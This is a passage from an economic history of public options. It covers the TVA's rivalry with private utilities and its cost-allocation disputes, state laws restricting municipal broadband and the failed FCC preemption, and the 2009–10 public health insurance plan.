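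Roosevelt proposed two remedies that people often confuse. The first was to give any community unhappy with its power company the right to hold a referendum and set up its own service. He called this right a "birch rod" in the cupboard, and thought few communities would need to use it because companies would behave better once they knew communities had it. The second was for the federal government to generate power at four sites, on the St Lawrence, Tennessee, Colorado and Columbia rivers, each of them "a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public".

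The TVA turned out to be much better as a birch rod than as a yardstick. The birch rod is a threat, like the public seller's standing offer in the price model, and it can work even if nobody knows what electricity costs to produce. A yardstick is a measurement, so its accuracy depends on the accounts behind it.

Roosevelt asked Congress for the Authority on 10 April 1933 and signed the Act on 18 May, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*. In Portland he had wanted private companies to have the first chance to distribute government power, but the Act favoured public customers. Any contract to sell power to a private company for resale had to let the Authority cancel on five years' notice if states, counties or cities needed the electricity. The Authority could also control the prices that its local distributors charged households.

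David Lilienthal, the director in charge of power, published his first rates in September 1933. The magazine Financial History (2022) reports that a household using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year would pay 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average American household then used 600 kilowatt-hours a year at 5.52 cents each, for about $33, so Lilienthal was offering twice the electricity for slightly less money. He set the rates before the Authority had generated any power, using the costs he expected once its plants were running at full efficiency, and he needed people to buy far more electricity than they ever had.

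They did, on the Authority's own figures and those of the industry's trade association:

| Average household | 1933 | 1940 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley: cents per kilowatt-hour | 5.83 (estimate) | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| Alabama: cents per kilowatt-hour | not given | 2.69 | 2.18 |
| United States: cents per kilowatt-hour | 5.52 | 3.92 | 2.98 |
| Tennessee Valley: kilowatt-hours a year | 600 (estimate) | 1,331 | 2,762 |
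| United States: kilowatt-hours a year | 600 | 924 | 1,625 |

The gap in average prices overstates the gap in rates. Utilities charged less for each additional block of electricity, so a household that used more paid a lower average price even on the same rate schedule. In Alabama, where a private company served most of the state, the average price fell by 19 percent between 1940 and 1949. The average household's bill rose from $32.50 to $41.65 because homes used 58 percent more electricity, which fits Roosevelt's prediction in Portland that lower prices would lead households to use far more appliances.

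### The utilities fight back

The industry had been arguing against public power since well before the Authority existed. According to DeSmog (2023), a climate news site citing the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the National Electric Light Association ran a huge propaganda campaign in the 1920s. Its members produced more than 90 percent of the country's electricity. The Federal Trade Commission began to investigate in 1928, looking first at the industry's publicity in schools, colleges and newspapers and then at company finances, according to TIME's *Power Probe*. The commission's *Utility corporations* (1936) includes a separate report on publicity and propaganda. Roosevelt had already used the investigation's findings in Portland, where he accused the companies of spreading lies through schools, newspapers and universities, with help from a former head of the Republican National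 Committee.

The financial half of the inquiry probably hurt the companies more. Senator George Norris of Nebraska, citing the commission's figures in 1932, said that the main companies had overstated their capital by $520 million. Customers had to supply a profit on that amount too. Meanwhile the utility empire of Samuel Insull, who had controlled the association, collapsed after raising more than $1.5 billion from investors. The Center for Biological Diversity (2022), an environmental group, credits the inquiry with leading to the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The act was the kind of regulation Hoover claimed to prefer, and the industry fought it too.

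Wendell Willkie, president of Commonwealth and Southern, led much of that fight. His holding company owned the main private utilities around the Tennessee Valley. In October 1933 he offered to buy all the Authority's electricity for about $500,000 a year, which would have made it his supplier instead of his competitor. According to Financial History, Lilienthal responded by announcing a contract with the city-owned system in Tupelo, Mississippi, which began taking the electricity in February 1934. Lilienthal also proposed that the Authority use compulsory purchase to take over private transmission lines in several counties.

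Willkie's Alabama subsidiary then agreed to sell the Authority some of its lines, and a group of the subsidiary's preferred stockholders sued to cancel the deal and won an injunction in the trial court. Before the case was over, the industry's spokesman, Thomas McCarter, invited the government to join the companies in a test of the Act's constitutionality. The chairman of the Federal Power Commission replied that he could find no parallel for the idea in American history, TIME reported. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936) the Supreme Court upheld the contract by eight votes to one. It ruled only on Wilson Dam, the old Army project at Muscle Shoals, and held that because the government had lawfully built the dam for defence and navigation, it could sell the electricity like any other property.

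That left the newer dams open to legal challenge, and a larger group of utilities sued within months. An injunction in December 1936 held up the Authority's expansion. In *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, the trial court eventually sided with the Authority, describing each dam as part of one system for navigation, flood control, defence and power. In 1939 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the claims of the remaining eighteen companies without deciding whether the programme was constitutional. The companies had no exclusive franchises, so they had no legal right to be free of competition, even from the government.

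The companies lost every final judgment, but their lawsuits delayed the Authority by several years. The Authority sold slightly less power in the 1938 fiscal year than in 1937, and its power business lost about $749,000 over its first six years.

Willkie sold Tennessee Electric Power in August 1939 for about $78.6 million. Thirty-three cities and cooperatives paid $33.7 million of that, according to Financial History, and the Authority paid the rest. Willkie's shareholders therefore received cash, which Chile's independent pharmacies could not expect. In 1940 the Authority's power revenue almost tripled, and Willkie ran for president against Roosevelt and lost.

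The lasting settlement came twenty years later. By the 1950s the Authority needed coal plants as well as dams, and President Eisenhower disliked paying for them. In 1953 he complained that the whole country was subsidising cheap power for one region, which could then lure industry away from the others. In 1959 Congress let the Authority raise its own money by selling bonds. In exchange, the law barred it from selling power more than about five miles beyond the area where it had been the main supplier on 1 July 1957. People in the industry call this boundary the "fence" (Vanderbilt Law School, 2024). Towns outside it could no longer threaten to leave their private power company for the TVA.

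### Dividing the cost of a dam

A dam on the Tennessee controls floods, deepens the river for barges and generates electricity. Some of its costs, such as those of the generators or a lock, clearly belong to one purpose. Most of the concrete serves all three, and the Act required the Authority's board to divide that joint cost among them. If the board assigned less of it to power, the Authority could sell electricity at lower rates and still claim to cover its costs.

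Arthur Morgan, the Authority's first chairman, fell out with Lilienthal and accused him of planning to shift costs onto navigation and flood control, which would make the yardstick a "subterfuge". Roosevelt removed Morgan in 1938. Later that year the Authority published how it had divided the $94.1 million cost of its first three dams, and TIME explained the calculation. Equipment used only for power cost $24.0 million and flood and navigation works about $6.7 million, which left $63.5 million in joint costs. The board charged 40 percent of the joint costs to power, bringing power's total to $49.4 million, or 52 percent of the whole.

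Power's share of the total cost could have ranged from 25 percent, if it had carried none of the joint cost, to 93 percent, if it had carried all of it. But nobody seriously proposed either extreme, and smaller changes matter less. Raising power's part of the joint cost from 40 to 50 percent moves its share of the total from 52 to 59 percent. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), a paper for civil engineers, made this point in the Authority's defence.

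The Authority later adopted a more elaborate rule, which it applied to 16 dams as they stood in June 1945. For each purpose, it estimated what a separate system giving the same result would cost, provided the benefits justified building one. It then subtracted what it had already spent on that purpose alone and divided the joint costs in proportion to the remainders:

| Purpose | Separate system ($m) | Already spent on it alone ($m) | Remainder ($m) | Share of joint cost |
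|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 225.5 | 41.3 | 184.3 | 30% |
| Flood control | 227.7 | 47.3 | 180.4 | 30% |
| Power | 374.9 | 128.6 | 246.3 | 40% |

Under this method, no purpose should be charged more than it would have cost to serve separately. The method's weakness is that all three cost estimates describe systems that nobody built, and the benefits that were supposed to justify them were hard to forecast. In 1926 the Army's engineers predicted that the river would carry 17 million tons of traffic by 1940. In 1947 it carried 2.9 million tons.

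*Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a federal survey from about 1950, describes an independent review by the Federal Power Commission in 1949. The reviewers accepted the Authority's method, and the commission's chairman added that power revenue at existing rates could repay, with interest, the entire investment, including the navigation and flood works.

Critics reasonably complained that the Authority did not count all its capital as a cost of power. FEE, a free-market foundation, objected that a private company's dam might control floods too, but the company had to count the dam's full cost as the cost of power. TIME noted that the Authority's wholesale rates were 60 percent of private ones, and suggested that private utilities could undersell it if they too could write off half their capital.

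The dispute over joint costs mattered less for household rates than it might seem. In fiscal 1940 the Authority received about 0.42 cents for each kilowatt-hour it sold, while households in the valley paid 2.15 cents, because most of a household's bill paid for local wires and service. Charging all the joint costs to power would have raised power's capital by 77 percent. If wholesale prices had risen by the same proportion, households would have paid roughly 2.5 cents. Cities probably paid more than the average wholesale price, but even if they had paid double that average before the increase, households would have paid 2.8 cents, still well below the national average of 3.92.

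Taxes and interest further complicated the comparison. The Authority paid no federal income tax and had no shareholders to pay, and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank on the left, expected rates to rise if private owners took over and had to cover both. The Authority's 1938 calculation used an interest rate of 3 percent, and each extra percentage point on the $49.4 million would have cost it $494,000 a year, about 9 percent of its power revenue in fiscal 1939. A private manager could fairly say that matching its prices would take the Treasury's credit as well as good management. A public data centre that served weather forecasters, the military and a public chatbot would raise the same argument over who should pay for the building.

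### What happened to rates

Financial History calls the yardstick unworkable but adds that private utilities near the Authority's territory followed it in cutting their prices, as we would expect if the threat of public competition disciplined them. Other things also pushed rates down in the 1930s, however, including the new holding-company law and the cheap federal loans that built rural cooperatives.

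In *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, Emmons (1993) concluded that, across the industry, Roosevelt's policy of adding competitors worked better than regulating each utility as a natural monopoly. Emmons (1997) compared utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people in 1930 and 1942, before and after the main reforms, and found that regulation, public ownership and competition each lowered prices. The study estimated supply and demand together because price affects how much electricity people use, and use affects the cost of delivering it.

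Prices in large cities may not be typical. Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, collected prices for more than 15,000 markets, covering nearly all the electricity that American homes used. At typical levels of monthly use, the gap between the prices charged by public and private utilities was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940.

Similar public and private prices could mean that public ownership had no effect, or that private companies cut their prices for fear that the town would take over. The more effective that threat was, the smaller the price gap would be. Kitchens and Jaworski favour the second explanation. They think that towns could respond to complaints by going public, and that elections and the growth of private supply kept public systems in check. The more than 550 elections on municipal ownership held between 1934 and 1939 lend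 this some support, because they gave private companies good reason to take the threat seriously. But comparing prices can't show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe what private companies would have charged without a potential public rival.

### What happened to the valley

Roosevelt also expected cheap power to make a poor region richer. Kitchens (2014), in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*, followed counties from 1929 to 1955 and found that the Authority had little effect on growth in the South. He attributes this to the contracts the Authority signed to expand its territory. In earlier work from the same project, he found that households in counties with Authority contracts paid about the same for electricity as households elsewhere, although large manufacturers paid a lower rate.

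*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) reports a more favorable result than Kitchens, but it measures something broader. Kitchens compared counties near the dams with others in the same state, which isolates the effect of electricity. Kline and Moretti compared the whole region with places that did not get an authority, so their estimate includes the effects of the roads, the canal and the rest of the spending. Their best comparison group is 828 counties in 25 states that might have had an authority, because Congress considered setting up similar ones in other river basins but never did.

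Between 1940 and 1960, when federal spending was high, manufacturing jobs in the valley grew about 10 percentage points faster per decade than in comparison counties, and farm jobs about 12 points faster. After 1960 the farm gains disappeared and the manufacturing gains continued. Kline and Moretti put the programme's long-run benefits to the nation at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion. They also estimate that losses in other regions cancelled out the valley's gains from factories clustering together, so the surplus comes from better infrastructure. Their result is a good argument for building roads and dams in a poor region. It is very little evidence on whether a public seller disciplines private ones, because the study can't separate the effect of the electricity from that of the rest of the programme.

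### Why it survived

The Authority started with Wilson Dam, which the Army had already built, so opponents couldn't block its construction. The dam gave the Authority power to sell within months and a safe legal footing in *Ashwander*. The river had more good sites upstream, and the war made dams a national priority because aluminium plants needed electricity. By 1945 the Authority was the country's largest electricity supplier.

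Congress also funded the TVA for decades, giving it about $20 billion (in 2000 dollars) between 1934 and 2000, almost three quarters of it between 1940 and 1958. At its peak in the early 1950s, the subsidy was worth about $750 a year to a typical household in the valley, or 10 percent of its income. By the time Congress ended the subsidy, the power system could fund itself from its own revenue and from bonds that investors treated as if the federal government guaranteed them.

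The Authority's customers were probably its best protection. It sold mostly to cities and cooperatives that owned their local lines, 95 cities and 50 cooperatives by 1950, so an attack on it was also an attack on the towns' own electric departments. Olson's logic began to work in its favour because, as Schmalensee observes, taxpayers everywhere share the cost of the federal power agencies while a few states get most of the benefit. When President Obama's 2014 budget raised the possibility of selling the Authority, Republican lawmakers, whose party had once called it socialism, described the idea as "a very bad idea" and even "bizarre", and no sale followed.

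The TVA survived, but attempts to copy it failed. In 1937 Norris proposed seven more authorities, and newspapers expected the bill to pass. It died after cabinet members quarrelled over how much authority the new bodies should have and the electric companies opposed letting them generate electricity. Ten more bills failed after 1945. The federal government did build dams on the Columbia and elsewhere, but it sold the electricity through agencies with narrower duties than the TVA's.

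Within its service area, the Authority is no longer a public option in the strict sense, since households there can't choose a private supplier. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that 140 of the Authority's 154 local utilities had signed 20-year contracts with it, while a few near the boundary were considering leaving and wanted Congress to open the Authority's transmission lines to outside power. Welton, Phillips and Luke (2025), in *Not Just Another Utility*, call the Authority's record mixed but find that it delivers cheaper and cleaner electricity than investor-owned utilities do.

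## City-owned broadband and the state laws against it

Many of the towns that took over their electric lines in the 1930s still own them, and some have since run fibre-optic cable along the same poles. Chattanooga's Electric Power Board (EPB), which took over the city's private system when Willkie sold it in 1939, started planning a fibre network in 1996 and opened it to homes in 2009. Under this arrangement, usually called *municipal broadband*, a local government owns the network and sells internet access over it, normally in competition with a cable company and a telephone company. Community Networks' *Community Network Map* shows 400 such networks serving more than 700 communities. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which runs the site, campaigns for municipal broadband.

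Cable and telephone companies have fought these networks as hard as the power companies fought the TVA, but mostly in state capitols. A city has only the powers its state gives it, so a company can keep all of a state's cities out of its market by winning over one legislature. Lawyers call it *preemption* when a higher level of government forbids or limits what a lower one may do. In broadband, states preempt their cities, whereas under the proposals to preempt state AI laws, the federal government would override the states.

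### Why cities build

Laying cable costs far more than using it. *Defining Municipal Broadband Roadblocks* (2019), from the provider-comparison website BroadbandNow, puts digging at up to 90 percent of the cost of underground fibre. A second company rarely wants to repeat that expense for a share of the same customers. An order from the Federal Communications Commission (2015), the national telecoms regulator, reported that 61 percent of American homes had fewer than two providers offering 25 megabits per second (Mbps), then its new standard for broadband. In the counties around Chattanooga, outside EPB's network, the figure was 95 percent.

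Chattanooga's electric utility, EPB, built its network partly because it wanted fibre to run a "smart" grid. Selling internet access over the same cable added revenue at a modest extra cost. Wilson, a city in eastern North Carolina that also has its own electricity system, built its network because residents were unhappy with the prices and quality of existing service. Their complaints led the city council to begin studying a municipal cable system in 1990. The cable company promised to upgrade to fibre and, by Wilson's account, never did.

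In 2005 Wilson linked its own buildings with fibre, and medical offices, schools and businesses asked to join. City leaders wanted Time Warner Cable or the telephone company, Embarq, to build a wider network or share the work. They later said Time Warner "laughed in our faces". In 2006 the council voted unanimously to have the city build the network, and in 2008 the city began signing up customers under the name Greenlight.

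The threat of public competition, which Roosevelt called a birch rod, failed in Wilson in 1990 but has worked elsewhere. The FCC's order mentions a county that only commissioned a feasibility study, after which the incumbent moved up improvements it had budgeted for later years. A state law that stops cities from building networks also removes this threat, even where the city would never have built one.

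### What the state laws do

Few states ban municipal broadband outright. Nebraska comes closest, since only public power suppliers are exempt from its ban and they may not sell to households. Nevada forbids cities of 25,000 people or more from providing telecoms services. Some states ban only part of the business. Missouri lets cities sell internet access but not telephone or television service. That restriction mattered a great deal when most households bought all three in one package, and the FCC concluded that cities needed to sell the package to stay profitable.

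Other states require a referendum first. Minnesota used to require 65 percent of the vote before a city could run a telephone exchange. A referendum lets the incumbent spend money campaigning against the plan, as Comcast did in Holland, Michigan, in 2022, when the city asked voters to approve a bond for a fibre network. *Holland, Michigan's Long-Awaited Community Fiber Network Goes Live* (Bode, 2026) reports that Comcast spent an estimated $110,000 on mailers, radio advertisements, polling and consultants in a city of about 34,000. Two thousand households paying $55 a month bring in that much every month, so a successful campaign would have been cheap. Voters still approved the network by a wide margin.

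The network connected its first customers in late 2026 and charges $45 a month for 2 gigabits per second, or 2,000 Mbps. Bode, who writes for the institute's website, calls this a dramatic improvement on Comcast. Comcast had its own reasons for opposing the plan, but voters also faced a possible cost, because the vote allowed a property tax of up to 1.5 mills, or $1.50 a year for each $1,000 of taxable value. A household whose home has a taxable value of $100,000 could pay up to $12.50 a month, whether or not it subscribes.

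*Imputed-cost rules* make a city add to its prices the taxes, borrowing costs and fees that a private company would pay. The argument for them is a fair one, and critics also made it about the TVA's tax exemption and cheap credit. Their effect depends on the size of the charge. In the worked example, where two private firms charge 46.67 and the public seller's unit cost is 30, an imputed charge of 5 would put the public price at 35 and still save buyers nearly 12 a unit. A charge of 17 would put it at 47, above the private price, and the public seller would have no effect on the market. The statutes rarely specify how to calculate the charge. Gonsalves (2024) warns in *The State of State Preemption*, the institute's survey of these laws, that Louisiana's version invites endless litigation because nobody has agreed on a standard. An incumbent can therefore sue over the price as soon as the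 city sets it.

A *territorial limit* keeps the city from selling beyond its boundaries or its electric service area, much as the 1959 "fence" confined the TVA. The city can still serve its own residents, but it has fewer customers over whom to spread the network's large fixed costs. Opelika, Alabama, finished its network in 2014 and failed three times to get the state law changed so that it could sell in neighbouring Auburn. In 2018 the city announced that it would sell the network to a private company for $14 million, according to BroadbandNow's *Municipal Broadband Remains Roadblocked In 16 States* (2024).

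Pennsylvania gives the local telephone company a right of first refusal. A city that wants to sell broadband must first ask the company to provide service at the speed the city wants. If the company agrees within two months, it has 14 months from the request to deliver, and the city has to stay out. The city can't object that the company's service costs too much or reaches only some homes.

### North Carolina's law

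When Greenlight opened, Time Warner's fastest home service in Wilson was 10 Mbps for $57 a month, and Greenlight charged $35 for the same speed. This threatened Time Warner's prices well beyond Wilson, because the company had customers across the state, in many cities that could copy Wilson.

From 2007 to 2010, cable and telephone companies backed bills to restrict city networks, but none of the bills passed. One version would have required a referendum even for routine repairs. The legislature passed a law in 2011. O'Boyle and Mitchell's *The Empire Lobbies Back* describes an intense campaign over several years by Time Warner, AT&T, CenturyLink (which had absorbed Embarq) and others. The FCC cited an estimate that those three companies spent more than $1 million on it over five years. A consultant calculated that Greenlight was saving Wilson's residents more than $1 million a year compared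 with what Time Warner charged elsewhere. If that is roughly right, the companies would have recovered their spending by preventing just one more network like Wilson's.

The political committees of six telecoms companies and two related associations also gave $1.6 million to state candidates between 2006 and 2011, according to a National Institute on Money in State Politics study reported in Government Technology's *Did Money Influence North Carolina Broadband Bill*. Legislators who voted for the bill had received 76 percent more on average than those who voted against it, and its four main sponsors averaged $9,438 each, as Community Networks noted. These gaps don't show that donations bought votes, because companies also give to legislators who already agree with them or who hold powerful posts. Donations don't explain the timing very well either, since the companies had been giving for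 years while their bills failed. The bill that passed came just after Republicans won both chambers in the 2010 elections, and the governor, a Democrat, declined to veto it.

The new law's title began "An Act to Protect Jobs and Investment". *State of North Carolina v. FCC* (2016), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in the case that followed, describes the law's terms. Cities could sell service only inside their own limits. They had to set prices as if they bore a private company's costs, make payments in place of taxes, and follow all the rules for private companies as well as the usual rules for cities. They could not support broadband with money from another service, though a private company with several lines of business could. Before starting, a city had to hold hearings over 75 days, win voters' approval in a special election and invite private partners to bid. The FCC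 calculated that these steps could delay a project by about 27 months.

The law's exemption for areas without service covered only census blocks where at least half the homes had no high-speed access except by satellite. The law also exempted existing networks that stayed within certain limits, so Greenlight survived and its customers had no reason to protest. Gonsalves reports that no city in the state has built a new network since.

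### The FCC loses in court

EPB and Wilson petitioned the FCC to override their states' laws. EPB wanted to remove the words "within its service area" from a 1999 Tennessee statute. It could not legally sell broadband to the neighbouring communities that kept asking for it. Wilson provided electricity in six counties but broadband in only one.

The FCC relied on Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires it to speed up broadband by "removing barriers to infrastructure investment" and promoting competition. In 2015 it granted EPB's petition and most of Wilson's. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court had refused to let federal law override Missouri's ban on municipal telecoms. The justices reasoned that overriding a ban would not give a city the power to sell telecoms, because "freedom is not authority". The FCC argued that its case was different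 because Tennessee and North Carolina had already authorised their cities to sell broadband. It said that by then restricting how the cities did so, the states were making communications policy, which is the FCC's job.

In August 2016 the Sixth Circuit ruled for the states, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The majority compared a state to a company's board of directors, which can make decisions for the company's divisions. It reasoned that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to hand those decisions to cities, and that Section 706 does not mention cities. The court also found it odd that, under the FCC's position, a state could ban municipal broadband completely but could not allow it with conditions.

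The judges accepted most of the FCC's account of the benefits. "We do not question the public benefits," they wrote, in a passage quoted in *6th Circuit Reverses FCC's Preemption of State Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016). The Tennessee Attorney General (2016) agreed that the case "was not about access to broadband" but about federal power over the state. Because the case was about that power, no evidence about prices could have saved the order. Even the Justice Department's antitrust division, writing on behalf of the United States, told the court that it took no position.

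North Carolina's legislature then let Wilson temporarily serve Pinetops, a small nearby town that had asked for Greenlight, until a private company arrived. Suddenlink, a cable company, later arrived, and BroadbandNow reports that Wilson had to stop its service there.

### How many states, and which have changed their minds

In October 2024 Gonsalves counted 16 states that restrict city-owned broadband: Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Michigan, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia and Wisconsin. The institute's website still sent readers to that list in December 2026, which suggests that the same 16 states still had restrictions.

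In 2019 BroadbandNow listed 25 states and the institute listed 19, because BroadbandNow included any law that made city networks harder to build, while the institute followed a law firm that counted only serious barriers. BroadbandNow's list included Connecticut, for example, where regulators had barred cities from using their reserved space on utility poles for broadband, and Colorado, whose referendum rule the law firm had called a "mere annoyance". BroadbandNow's total fell to 18 in 2021, and by September 2024 the site listed the same 16 states as the institute, plus three with lesser obstacles (Iowa, Oregon and Wyoming).

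Colorado's experience supports the law firm's view. From 2005, the state's cities could build broadband networks only after winning a local vote. Campaigners learned how to win those votes, and more than 120 communities had opted out by the time the legislature repealed the rule in May 2023. Longmont won its vote in 2011, and about two thirds of its homes and businesses now use the city's network, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University.

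Arkansas and Washington loosened their laws in 2021, after the pandemic had moved work and school online. Arkansas's Republican legislature voted for the change unanimously. Minnesota followed in 2024. The Temple researchers tracked state preemption in more than ten policy areas between 2019 and 2024 and found that the number of states preempting their cities fell in only two, broadband and elections.

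Incumbents have still won some recent fights. In 2021 a repeal bill in Montana passed two votes in the House and died on the third, after dozens of supporters switched sides. Its sponsor, Kelly Kortum, blamed last-minute lobbying. According to Community Networks' *The State of State Preemption*, he thought the bill's early support had surprised the telecoms companies and that they started lobbying in earnest only after it survived on the House floor. The same year an anonymous amendment to Ohio's budget would in effect have banned new city networks. Legislators removed it after residents, businesses and local officials protested and the Republican governor objected. Ohio already had city networks with customers, including one in Wadsworth that dates from 1997, and people who use a service will defend it, as Sitaraman and Alstott predicted.

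Congress could settle the matter by passing the clear statement the Sixth Circuit asked for. Democrats introduced a bill to do so in 2021, while Republicans introduced a package that would have banned city networks nationwide. That year's infrastructure law, which set aside $42.5 billion for new networks, only required states to "ensure the participation" of municipal and other non-traditional providers. Gonsalves complains that nobody has enforced even that requirement, and that states with restrictive laws are still receiving their share of the money.

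### What happens to prices

Comcast raised its cable television rates in Chattanooga every year from 1993 to 2008, by about 154 percent in all, or a little over 6 percent a year. It stopped raising them in December 2008, as EPB's network neared completion, and later cut them. In 2009 it spent $15 million improving its service in the area, and its fastest download speed rose from 8 Mbps in 2008 to 105 Mbps in 2013. These figures come mainly from EPB's petition and have no comparison group. Cable companies were raising speeds across the country in those years, and the country was in a deep recession in December 2008.

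Wilson provides better evidence because neighbouring towns had the same cable company and no Greenlight. In 2009 Time Warner raised its rates around Wilson and held them steady in the city. By 2010 its basic cable package cost $51.95 a month in Wilson and $59.95 in Raleigh. It also raised its top internet speed in Wilson, which a spokesperson attributed to "the competitive environment". Greenlight had about a third of the market, which means many of the people who benefited never signed up for it. A competitive public option is supposed to work this way. Chile's pharmacies had the opposite effect, probably because they, unlike Greenlight, did not match or beat the private product.

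But the evidence comes from two atypical cities that were petitioning a sympathetic regulator. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the FCC that low city prices have a hidden cost, because a city that takes the customers in dense areas, who are cheap to serve, leaves the private company with fewer people to share the cost of its rural lines. The FCC replied that EPB and Wilson were asking for permission to serve their rural neighbours. That is a good answer for those two cities, but not for a city that serves only the area within its limits.

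Claims about jobs are much weaker than those about prices. One study's estimate was that EPB's network had created 3,716 net jobs by 2011, while the local chamber of commerce counted more than 1,000. A trade group for fibre companies claimed over 7,000 by including employers such as Volkswagen, which chose Chattanooga in 2008, before EPB sold fibre service to any home.

### What happens to the money

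Some city networks have failed badly. Provo, Utah, borrowed about $39 million to build one and sold it to Google in 2013 for one dollar, and residents went on paying off the bonds through their utility bills. Burlington, Vermont, kept its network running with about $17 million of the city's pooled cash. Moody's cut the city's credit rating, and Citibank, which had financed the equipment, sued for more than $30 million. Burlington later sold the network to a private company.

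To find out how common such trouble is, Christopher Yoo and Timothy Pfenninger of the University of Pennsylvania identified 88 city fibre projects for *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (2017). Only 20 published broadband accounts separate from their electricity accounts. Between 2010 and 2014, 11 of the 20 spent more cash than they took in. Seven of the other nine earned so little that recovering their costs would have taken more than 60 years, longer than the fibre was likely to last.

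The Institute for Local Self-Reliance replied that five years is too short a period, especially just after a recession, and that the method ignored future growth and benefits outside the accounts. The objection about growth is strong, because a city pays for nearly the whole network before it has many customers, so its early cash flow is a poor guide to its later cash flow. UTOPIA, a network shared by a group of Utah cities, passed 70,000 subscribers after adding 11,256 in 2024, and half of them had joined in the previous three or four years, according to Community Networks' *state preemption*. Accounts that end in 2014 miss all of that growth. They do show how long taxpayers may have to wait for it, though, and UTOPIA's member cities pledged tax revenue to cover its debts in the meantime.

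The same website attacks a later study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which concluded that most local governments lack the competence and scale to run broadband as well as private companies do. That study also covered 20 networks, and its author acknowledged that the sample was too small to represent the other networks.

Separate accounts are hard to produce when a broadband network shares its cables with an electricity system, a joint-cost problem the TVA also had. EPB's fibre carries both television and signals for the grid, and a federal stimulus grant of about $111 million helped pay for the smart grid. The FCC accepted that EPB's broadband business did not draw on its electricity revenue. But that finding depends on how EPB divides the cost of the fibre between the two businesses, and a rival without a grant will reasonably object that its own costs are different.

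In Wilson, critics said that the city had moved more than $11 million from its electricity and gas funds to support Greenlight. The FCC answered only that the transfers did not prove the network had harmed consumers. If the consultant's estimate of $1 million in yearly savings is right, residents as a group would recover that sum in about eleven years. But a household that used a lot of electricity and had no cable or internet service would have paid for part of the network and received nothing from it.

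## Health insurance and student loans: two public options in one Congress

Most of the broadband fights took place in state capitols. In March 2010 Congress settled two larger fights over public options within a week of each other. Incumbents won the one over health insurance and lost the one over student loans. The House had voted for a public health insurer the previous November, but the Affordable Care Act, which President Obama signed on 23 March, did not create one. On 30 March he signed a companion act that stopped banks and other private lenders from making federally guaranteed student loans. From that July, the government made all new federal student loans itself.

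### A Medicare for people under 65

Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, did most to design the public insurer that Congress argued over. The 2009 bills set up *exchanges*, marketplaces where people without insurance from an employer could buy a regulated private plan, usually with a federal subsidy. In *Healthy Competition* (Hacker, 2009), he proposed adding a government plan modelled on Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65. In *The Original and Still the Best* (Hacker, 2021), he recalls that he wanted it to be a backup where few private insurers operated, a benchmark for other insurers, and a "backstop" on costs that would use the federal government's buying power with hospitals and doctors.

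The backstop mattered most because insurers spend most of their premiums on medical care. A public insurer that pays hospitals the same rates as private insurers can save only on administration and profit. Medicare sets its own rates, and private insurers sometimes pay hospitals 50 percent more than Medicare does, according to *The Irony of Health Care's Public Option*.

Suppose a private plan charges $100, of which $85 pays for care and $15 covers administration and profit. A public plan spends $12 on administration, but its members use 8 percent more care, because they are a little sicker and the plan refuses fewer treatments. If the public plan pays 15 percent less than the private plan for each treatment, its care costs $78 and it can charge $90. If it pays the same rates, its care costs $92 and it has to charge $104.

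These numbers are made up, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reached much the same results for the two versions of the plan in 2009. In July it assessed a plan that would pay hospitals Medicare's rates and doctors 5 percent more than Medicare did (Congressional Budget Office, 2009), and in October it assessed one that would negotiate its rates with every hospital and doctor (Congressional Budget Office, 2009). The savings in the last row come from September estimates that the blog Crooks and Liars (2009) quoted from the newsletter CongressDaily.

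| | Medicare-based rates | Negotiated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, compared with private plans on the exchange | about 10% lower | somewhat higher |
| Share of exchange customers choosing it | about a third | about a fifth |
| Total enrolment | 11–12 million | about 6 million |
| Federal saving over ten years | $110 billion | $25 billion |

Projected enrolment fell partly because the exchange would have been smaller, with about 30 million customers under the October bill compared with 35 million under the July one. A third of 30 million is 10 million, so the lower share accounts for about four million of the lost members. The savings come from the smaller subsidies the government pays when premiums are lower. The CBO's *New CBO Cost Estimate for Health Care Legislation* assessed another draft, whose public plan would have paid close to private rates, and found that the plan made no substantial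 difference to the bill's cost or to enrolment.

In the price model at the start, a public seller has no effect once its cost and its quality gap together reach the private price. The negotiated plan's cost alone was above the private price. The plan would still have given people a choice in places with one private insurer or none, but it would not have restrained prices much elsewhere. A public AI service that rented chips from the big cloud companies at market prices would have much the same problem, and no government sets prices for chips the way Medicare sets rates for medical care.

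Both estimates assumed that the plan would attract sicker people than its rivals, which economists call *adverse selection*. The bills tried to correct for this by moving money from plans with healthy members to plans with sick ones, but the CBO expected the transfers to work only in part. The Brookings piece *R.I.P., Public Option* warned that the plan might end up with a disproportionate share of high-risk members and look inefficient even if it was well run.

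### How the House weakened it

Insurers feared that the public plan would be much bigger than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected. The Lewin Group, a consultancy owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, estimated that more than 100 million people would join if every employer could use the exchanges. The CBO's *Additional Information Regarding the Effects of Specifications* (2009) explained why its own estimate would be far smaller even with every employer eligible. Lewin had assumed a much wider gap in premiums, but in recent evidence from Medicare, the traditional program cost only 2 percent less than the private plans competing with it. Large firms had low administrative costs and less reason to leave their existing insurance. The CBO also expected some doctors and hospitals to refuse the plan, since the bill let them do so without leaving Medicare.

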